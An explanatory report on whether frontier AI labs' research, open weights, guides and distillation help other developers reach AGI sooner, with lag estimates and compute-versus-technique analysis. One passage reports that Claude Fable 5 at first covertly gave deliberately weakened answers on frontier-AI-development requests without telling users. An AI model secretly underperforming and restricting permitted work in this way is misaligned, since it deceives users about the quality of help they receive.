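# Do Leading AI Companies' Releases and Guidance Speed Other Developers Toward AGI?

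## What is the claim, and how could one company's release help another?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company whose best models are at or near the highest capability available at the time is usually called a frontier lab. Frontier labs publish research, sell access to their models, sometimes give a model away, and write guides that teach outside programmers how to build with these models. The spread of ideas, methods, code, data and trained models from one developer to others is called diffusion. Critics argue that diffusion brings other developers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, and that some of those developers take less care over safety than the company that helped them.

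AGI has no agreed definition, but it broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The choice of definition matters less here than it would for a forecast, because the dispute is over whether AGI comes sooner than it otherwise would, and for which developers.

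The "other developers" fall into two groups. Followers train their own models but are behind the frontier labs. Application developers train no large models and instead use someone else's to build products, such as a legal assistant that passes its users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. Only followers are on their own path to AGI, but application developers can still affect the pace because their fees help pay for the frontier labs' next models.

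### Three versions of the claim

The mildest form of the claim is that releases help followers catch up. Researchers can track this with capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a given level on a test and a follower's model matching it. A stronger form is that releases bring the whole field to AGI sooner, leaders included. The strongest is that releases help less cautious developers in particular, so a careful lab's releases work against its own aims.

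Suppose that a careful lab, releasing nothing, would reach AGI in six years and its nearest follower in ten. If the lab publishes and the follower then needs only seven years, the lag shrinks from four years to one, but the first AGI still arrives in six years. For the field as a whole to speed up, the leader has to speed up too. That could happen because no single lab finds every idea it needs, so followers who learn from its papers may publish improvements that it then uses, and because a rival close behind gives it a reason to hurry. If these effects sped up both labs equally, so that the leader took five years and the follower nine, AGI would come a year sooner, but a careless follower would still be four years behind the careful leader.

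The strongest claim can also hold when the middle one is false. If the follower that saved three years in the first case is careless, the careful lab has lost most of its lead, although the date of the first AGI has not moved. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues come close to this position in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how fields such as biology and nuclear technology handle dangerous knowledge. They expect tighter publication rules to have only a small effect on when AGI arrives, but they recommend them anyway, largely to limit who gets the knowledge.

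Wasil and colleagues base their argument on the unilateralist's curse, in which many parties can each take a risky step alone, so the outcome depends on the least careful of them. Even if 90 percent of the groups trying to build AGI are highly safety-conscious, they write, the remaining 10 percent may be the most likely to scale up and deploy powerful models. The risk grows with the number of capable developers. If, for example, each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being reckless, the probability that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, in a field of three, and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, in a field of twenty. A crowded field also puts pressure on careful developers. Wasil and colleagues imagine twenty labs all within three months of the leader, where any lab that pauses for safety work risks losing its place.

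That sum depends heavily on the independence assumption. A published method is of little use to a developer without the chips to use it, and the least careful groups may also be the worst equipped. Wasil and colleagues add the condition that the leaders be relatively responsible; if they are not, keeping knowledge among them may concentrate power in the wrong hands. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), stresses that danger and wants power over future AI spread widely rather than held by a handful of companies. However, he mostly has in mind people using AI, not rivals training it.

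### How help travels

The simplest way one company's release can help another is by describing a method. In 2022 DeepMind researchers released the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide a fixed budget of training compute between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers who followed the paper's method could get a better model from the same chips. Improvements in methods or data that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute are called algorithmic progress. Wasil and colleagues think the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

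Releasing a model's weights gives other developers the trained model itself, as well as any published account of how it was made. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and when they are open, anyone may download, run and modify them. Another developer can therefore start from a finished model and train it further. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, unsettled Silicon Valley in the summer of 2026 by coming close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

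Labs also publish tools and guides. A typical guide explains how to build an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model runs inside software called a scaffold. These guides are mainly for application developers, but a lab that is behind the leaders can also use them to build the same kind of scaffold around its own model.

A follower can also buy access to a frontier model, collect its answers to a very large number of questions, and train its own model on them. This is distillation, in the broad sense now common in the industry. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic called distillation much more compute-efficient than training from scratch, and judged that it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells such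 outputs. OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies took a milder line that month in an open letter, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, which defended distillation as a widely used technique for improving and checking models. More directly, a follower's engineers can ask the frontier model to write their training software.

A lab can help others without disclosing its methods, by showing that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first widely known reasoning model, which was trained largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details of the training to itself, but competitors learned that the approach worked, so money spent on it would probably not be wasted.

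Knowledge also spreads when people change companies. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the company's founders had worked out in 2019 how language models improve with size, and their team then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. They took that experience with them to Anthropic. The last route is competitive pressure. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 did not show rivals how to build a similar system, but Wasil and colleagues observe that it appears to have increased both the hype around AI and the speed of work on it.

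A lab has full control over whether it publishes a paper, posts weights or writes a guide. Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can always release something later but cannot take it back once released. It has partial control over how its models' outputs are used. Its terms can forbid customers to train competing models, as Anthropic's do, but it may still sell answers to a customer who hides that purpose. It cannot stop staff from leaving with what they know. Almost any successful product also shows other developers what is possible and puts competitive pressure on them, which a lab can avoid only by keeping both the model and news of it secret. A company could therefore stop publishing and still help others in most of these ways.

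### What the cautious labs have conceded

OpenAI, as well as its critics, has raised the idea that releases can do harm by helping others. Its Charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would grow in importance. "Safety and security" covers misuse as well as rivalry, so OpenAI was not quite admitting that papers speed other developers toward AGI. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI worried about a late race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Under the Charter, then, helping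 another developer could be a success if the developer met those conditions.

Anthropic was more explicit in "Core Views", published in March 2023. It defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, and said it generally did not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This is the middle version of the claim, which concerns the whole field. Anthropic also accepted that demonstrating a model can speed up other developers even if no paper is published. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research rather than release it, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

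Neither company appears to have withdrawn its statement. OpenAI's Charter was still online in June 2026, including the sentence on publishing, but the emphasis has shifted. In the April 2026 principles, Altman wrote nothing about publishing less, and he called OpenAI's earlier nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a "misplaced worry". OpenAI took from that episode the idea of iterative deployment, which means releasing each successive level of capability so that society can adapt to it.

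Anthropic's sentence on capabilities research was still online in July 2026, but the company had become less restrained about showing frontier capabilities. It once held Claude back until others had nearly caught up. In June 2026 it put Claude Fable 5 on sale to the public, and its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the model performed 10 to 20 points above Anthropic's previous model and other frontier models.

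That model came with a new kind of limit. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic described classifiers that detect requests for help with frontier model development, such as building the data pipelines and distributed computing systems for training, or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it was concerned about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". This is the strongest version of the claim, and a frontier lab made it about its own product, although Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

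At first, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After a day of protest, it apologized and made the limits visible. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its top model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would advance while the imbalance of power grew. Making the limits visible does not answer that objection. In terms of the three versions, the limit might slow followers without slowing the field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the episode strengthened the argument that safety talk serves to justify monopoly. Secrecy does protect a commercial lead, which is a reason to treat a lab's fear of helping others as weaker evidence than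 it first looks.

Admissions against a lab's own interest are harder to explain that way. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for frontier companies, including Anthropic, to slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argued that a leading lab can also draw rivals into a "race to the top" on safety (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety benefit doesn't make up for the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic's example leads others to join both races, on capabilities and on safety, and that even the "top" Anthropic has in mind is woefully inadequate.

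### The counterfactual test

None of these concessions quantifies the effect. Doing so requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the release. Let T₁ be the date a follower reaches some capability after a release, and T₀ the date it would have done so otherwise. The release accelerated the follower by T₀ − T₁, but only T₁ can be observed.

One lab might publish a method in January that a follower has working by June. If a second lab would otherwise have published the same method in May, the follower, needing the same five months, would have had it working by October. The January paper therefore saved the follower four months, rather than the years it would have needed to invent the method alone. If the follower had no chips to train on until the next year in either case, the paper saved it no time.

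The speed at which rivals copy a model is, taken alone, poor evidence of how much its release helped them. A developer that matches a new model within three months may have learned everything from the release, or may have been nearly finished when it came out. Researchers who traced the spread of GPT-3 had to consider which was true of each later model. The ways a release can help rivals also substitute for one another. If a lab withholds a paper but sells the model, rivals still have proof that the thing can work and outputs to train on, so the paper would have helped them only by what it added to those.

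The version of the claim about catching up depends on when the follower reaches the leader's present level, and the version about the whole field depends on when anyone first reaches AGI. The strongest version depends on how long after the careful leader the careless follower arrives. The effect can also be judged for a single release or for a company's whole existence, and the answers may differ. Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing the actual world with one in which the company did not exist, whereas a publication decision concerns one paper. Even if someone else would have made each of a lab's releases within a few months, a long run of them could still have moved the whole field forward by years.

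## How far behind the leading labs are other developers now?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on one broad index of capability. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets customers use it only as a service. Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the frontier labs keep their best models closed and followers make most of the strongest open-weight models. Other estimates from 2026 range from almost no lag to about eight months, mainly because the researchers chose different tests.

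### Computing the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the 93 days. The lag at release is the number of days between the release of an open-weight model's weights and the first day on which any publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Raschka used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, rather than the firm's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions.

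The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. No better open-weight model followed, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June, 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on December 1, and by December 3 that lag was 177 days.

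For earlier models, the same method gives a lag at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), 130 days for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026).

This kind of lag measures how long ago a leader reached the level a follower has just reached, so it doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 was at 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open-weight model would take to get there.

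### Other ways of measuring it

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the top model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests). For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the top model at the time was not significantly better. Averaging over days gives a longer lag than measuring only when open-weight models are released, because the lag grows between releases.

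Epoch allows for measurement error by recalculating the index many times on resampled scores. It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. Without that allowance, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scored 149.94, just below the 150.00 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025. Comparing the two scores directly would put GLM-5.1 eight months behind, although the difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

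Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted growth trends to the time horizons of open and closed models and measured the gap between the trends in months. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours at the same success rate. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, but the result is close to Epoch's.

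Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, had a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was already out by August 21, so about two months of that lag had built up since its release.

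*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind the leading models on cybersecurity tasks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it had fewer such tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

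The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading labs (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro's score was similar to that of GPT-5, released eight months earlier. To combine tests of very different difficulty into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and calculates the model's chance of solving the task from the difference between the two.

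### Why the answers differ

These estimates vary partly because they cover different followers at different times, but they vary nearly as much for a single model. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes Z.ai's own view of how the model compared on coding.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag at release |
|---|---|---|
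| Z.ai's own view, on coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated company network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

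Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. GPT-5.6 Sol had launched only a week earlier, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so judged by those tests alone, Kimi K3 had no lag. But it trailed in cyber capabilities, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after its launch. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

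Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which shortens its lag on those tests more than on real work. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, compared with eight on CAISI's. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus scored 60. Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also trailed Opus by 32 percent to 46 on cybersecurity challenges drawn from a public website. It may have been weaker at long practical tasks than at answering questions. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so it thinks its own estimate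 of four months may be too low.

For users with little money, the practical lag may be shorter than the measured one. Most of these comparisons give each model the same amount of text to work with, not the same amount of money. One full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and, at the developer's advertised price, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Where it is easy to tell a successful attempt from a failed one, the extra attempts might make up for some of the difference in ability.

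The size of the lag also depends on who counts as a follower. Open-weight developers are convenient to measure, but some followers keep their models closed. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, one day after Z.ai released GLM-5.1. In Epoch AI's data, Muse Spark scored 155.1, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier, while GLM-5.1 was eight months behind on the strict reading. Even a frontier lab can lag. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had only drawn level with September's Claude Fable 5.1, and two other models were ahead of both (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

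The lag also describes only the best open-weight model at any moment. Most developers who train their own models are further behind, and the least careful developers could be close to the leading labs or far behind them. Moonshot's three-month lag is therefore weak evidence about the developers who most worry the critics.

### Has the lag narrowed since 2024?

The gap has not clearly narrowed on broad measures. Raschka's figures for the lag at release rise and fall: 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 in July 2026, 64 in November and 175 for Ergo in December. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, and its figure for early 2026 is four months. The average difference in scores also rose slightly, from about seven points to eight.

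*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) tracked the lag of open-source models on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis provided, and found that the average was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most of the others had grown moderately. These results undercut the prediction in the title, which Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, based on a well-known chart of the Intelligence Index alone. The lag on that index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on December 3, 2026.

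Four of the 18 measures are themselves combined indices, so the measures overlap and their average is only a rough guide. Even so, the average was more accurate than Dborin's straight-line extrapolation. On December 3, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, though Raschka used the Progress Index, not the index Dborin had extrapolated.

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to drawing one long trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark is informative only for a limited period. Its creators design it to separate the models of the day, and it stops being informative once nearly all developers score close to the maximum. A 2023 test of school mathematics problems can't distinguish today's models, and nearly all 2023 models would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for today's.

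Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and use a separate set of tests for each. In their account, a frontier lab jumps ahead at the start of each era and the others then close the gap. They found that open-weight models matched each era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

This is the best evidence that followers are getting faster, but it covers only three eras, and the team chose the tests partly by subjective judgment. It also measures something different from Raschka's lag. If the leader also sped up, followers could match the first agentic model sooner than they matched the first reasoning model and still be just as far behind.

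The evidence that the gap has narrowed is firmer in cybersecurity, at least over a short period. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, then found one of four to seven months in July 2026. By December the lag had "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale in October, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June.

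The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, the figure Mozilla used, a 4.4-month lead lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. scaling01 puts the doubling time in software engineering at about four months, and at that pace the same lead would let closed models handle tasks more than twice as long.

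### Models that the labs keep to themselves

All these comparisons measure from the date a closed model becomes public, but the lab has usually had the model for some time by then. Suppose a frontier lab uses a finished model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower releases a matching model three months after that release. The public lag is three months. If the follower held its own model for one month before releasing it, the real lag was 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. Public figures therefore understate the distance whenever leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. Followers also hold models back. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before it published the weights, and Raschka counts only from the publication of the weights.

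The labs seldom reveal how long they hold a model before releasing it, so outsiders cannot measure the lag precisely. Claude Mythos Preview shows some of what a comparison of public models can miss. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a similar model. When CAISI tested models on building exploits for Chrome, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Counting only models on general sale would have cut GLM-5.2's gap to the top model from 36 points to about 20. The effect varied by test, however, and GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's other set of cybersecurity challenges.

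Limited release did not keep the capability rare for long. By late September, five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers judged that models with similar abilities had arrived, and named GLM-5.3 as one (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026: *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). That lag is in line with those for models sold to the public, though such a short lag does not prove that Z.ai copied anything.

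The hidden part of the lead could grow. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose model speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to keep that model private, and that some important systems may never be released. A lead of the same length would also matter more if AI research sped up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* points out that two months of company insiders' advance knowledge could then contain far more than it does now.

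## Are followers keeping up by copying, or by using more computing power?

A follower that stays three months behind the leading labs may depend on their ideas for most of its progress, or it may be making the same advances by itself a little later. The measured lag would be the same in both cases unless the leaders stopped sharing anything. Then a follower that depended on their ideas would fall far behind, while an independent one would hardly slow down.

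Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an equation that separates the two sources of progress. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long a leading country could pause AI development before a rival overtook it. In the model, a follower's progress each month has two parts:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The symbol δ (delta) is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion helps a follower most when it is far behind, because it has more left to learn from the leader. The help shrinks as the gap closes and stops when the follower catches up.

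Gan sets δ at 0.106, so diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. At the start of the simulation, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Gan calculated both numbers to fit two judgments, not measurements. The judgments come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development: the follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

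A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace with the leader would reach the leader's current level in six months if it held its speed. If it would really take 12, it must slow down as it gets closer, which in the model happens because diffusion fades. The more it slows, the more of its original speed must have come from the leader. The answer is sensitive to the inputs. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, Gan finds that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

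### The same lag with different dependence

Suppose that the leader advances at a constant speed v and the follower's own research advances at a constant speed u. The gap G grows by v − u each month and diffusion shrinks it by δG:

change in the gap per month = v − u − δG

The gap stops changing when δG equals v − u, which gives a steady gap of

G = (v − u) / δ

A follower whose own research is slower than the leader's settles at a fixed distance behind and never catches up. When the gap is wider than this distance, diffusion outweighs the leader's extra speed and the gap shrinks, while a narrower gap grows.

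Let v = 1, so one unit is the leader's progress in a month and a gap of five units is a five-month lag. Follower A does research at half the leader's speed but absorbs a lot from the leader. Follower B does nearly all of its research itself.

| | Follower A | Follower B |
|---|---|---|
| Own research speed, u | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fraction of the gap closed by diffusion each month, δ | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Steady gap | 0.5 / 0.10 = 5 months | 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 months |
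| Share of progress that comes from the leader | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Gap after a year with no diffusion | 5 + 12 × 0.5 = 11 months | 5 + 12 × 0.1 = 6.2 months |

Both followers would be five months behind on benchmarks, but a year of complete secrecy would more than double A's lag and add only about five weeks to B's. A follower with u = 1 and no diffusion that started five months behind would stay five months behind. So the fairly steady lag of open-weight models since 2023 is not, by itself, evidence that their developers are copying.

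Gan's equation also assumes that knowledge moves only from the leader to the follower, so the follower's discoveries never help the leader. It can therefore model followers catching up, but it cannot represent the claim that sharing brings the whole field to AGI sooner.

### Compute and technique in 809 models

Whether real followers are more like A or B depends partly on how much of a model's ability comes from technique, which can spread, and how much from compute, which each developer has to buy or rent. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated both in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

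They calculated training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. They then fitted this equation to all the models at once:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

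The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds have no maximum, unlike the score itself, so a tenfold increase in compute can raise them by the same amount at any starting score. That increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

The period effect covers any improvement that developers had in common, whatever their compute. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress. The effect rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Dividing by 0.79 converts that to powers of ten of compute, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

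At the frontier, the growth of compute mattered far more. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, which on its own predicts a gain of 2.9. Shared progress predicts another 0.7, and OpenAI's greater efficiency compared with Meta another 0.3. The actual gain was smaller than this total because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's, which subtracts 1.3. By this accounting, compute explains 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarize as 80 to 90 percent for frontier models.

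This comparison probably understates the importance of technique. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, so the comparison starts below the frontier and exaggerates the growth in compute. The 0.7 gain from shared progress is also sizable, since it would have raised a score of 30 percent to about 46 percent with no extra compute.

The developer effects, the "secret sauce" of the title, cover whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. The estimates for the frontier labs are too uncertain to be very useful. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.81, equivalent to about ten times the compute, but its standard error is 0.69, so the true advantage could easily be zero. We therefore can't tell from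 the regression whether the leaders had better techniques than their followers. Even within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as well as those at the 10th.

Technique mattered much more below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score at least 15 percent, a level that a model had already passed by January 2023. Among large developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and company-specific technique contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. A follower therefore needs a great deal of compute to match the newest model, but less and less to reach an older level of ability. AGI, however one defines it, is also a fixed level, so once a leader had reached it, similar savings could bring it within reach of developers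 who never had the compute to lead.

### What the regression leaves open

The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models had existed for only about six months. Mertens and colleagues found ten such models but excluded them because they couldn't count the compute the models use while answering. When they put the ten back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. The limited coverage of reasoning models is an important gap for a study of diffusion, because the method for training them was perhaps the most valuable technique to spread in those years.

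The main results also rest on a single benchmark. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute again mattered most at the frontier, but shared progress was larger, at 11-fold. The compute figures for several large closed models are outside estimates, but leaving those models out did not change the general pattern.

The bigger difficulty is that the study separates technique from compute but doesn't separate original techniques from borrowed ones. The period effect, or "shared progress", would be the same whether every developer had read a frontier lab's papers, universities had published the ideas, or many teams had found them separately. Copying can also end up in the developer effect. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the things that make a company efficient, so a company that trained on a rival's outputs would appear to have better techniques of its own.

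Test scores can also create a false impression of copying. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a maximum, a developer whose compute grows slowly will eventually score close to one whose compute grows faster, provided both keep improving. Both are approaching the same ceiling, and the leader gets there first. In the equation fitted by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold difference in compute separates a score of 69 percent from one of 50 percent, but near the top of the scale it separates 98 percent from about 96 percent. The follower at about 96 percent appears to have almost caught up, yet it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the leader. On measures with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader may keep its advantage or extend it.

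### Could copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese followers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). The essay concludes that followers probably can't overcome a disadvantage of that size by using their compute more efficiently.

The argument depends on whether a technique helps followers more than leaders. If everyone gets 7.5 times as much out of their chips, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. To close it, followers need improvements that the leaders lack, or that the leaders already had and paid to discover.

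Followers could try to invent more than the leaders do. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for savings, and they can risk trying untested methods because a failed training run costs them less. But testing ideas also takes compute, and most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, so the developers with the most chips benefit most. The leaders also have an advantage in hiring researchers, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

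Copying saves followers the work of discovering new methods, but it still takes time. Even a follower that understood all of a new model's methods on release day would have to train its own model. Epoch AI assumes that this takes three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. Some lags in late 2026 were shorter than that. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after a closed model had reached the same level. If a training run takes close to three months, Moonshot could not have waited for that release, worked out how it was done and then trained a model from scratch. It must already have been well into developing its model, or have improved an existing one with a shorter round of training.

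Followers also seem to get only some of the leaders' methods by copying. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on the final training runs of the models they release. If they could copy all of the leaders' methods, they could skip most of those experiments. But some of that compute may go toward getting borrowed methods to work, so the total may overstate how much original research they do.

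Epoch AI's other objection to the copying explanation is that leaders can copy too. They can read followers' papers and examine their open weights, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Studies of other industries suggest that such spillovers are real but modest. In one that Epoch AI cites, a 10 percent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is very different from compute efficiency.

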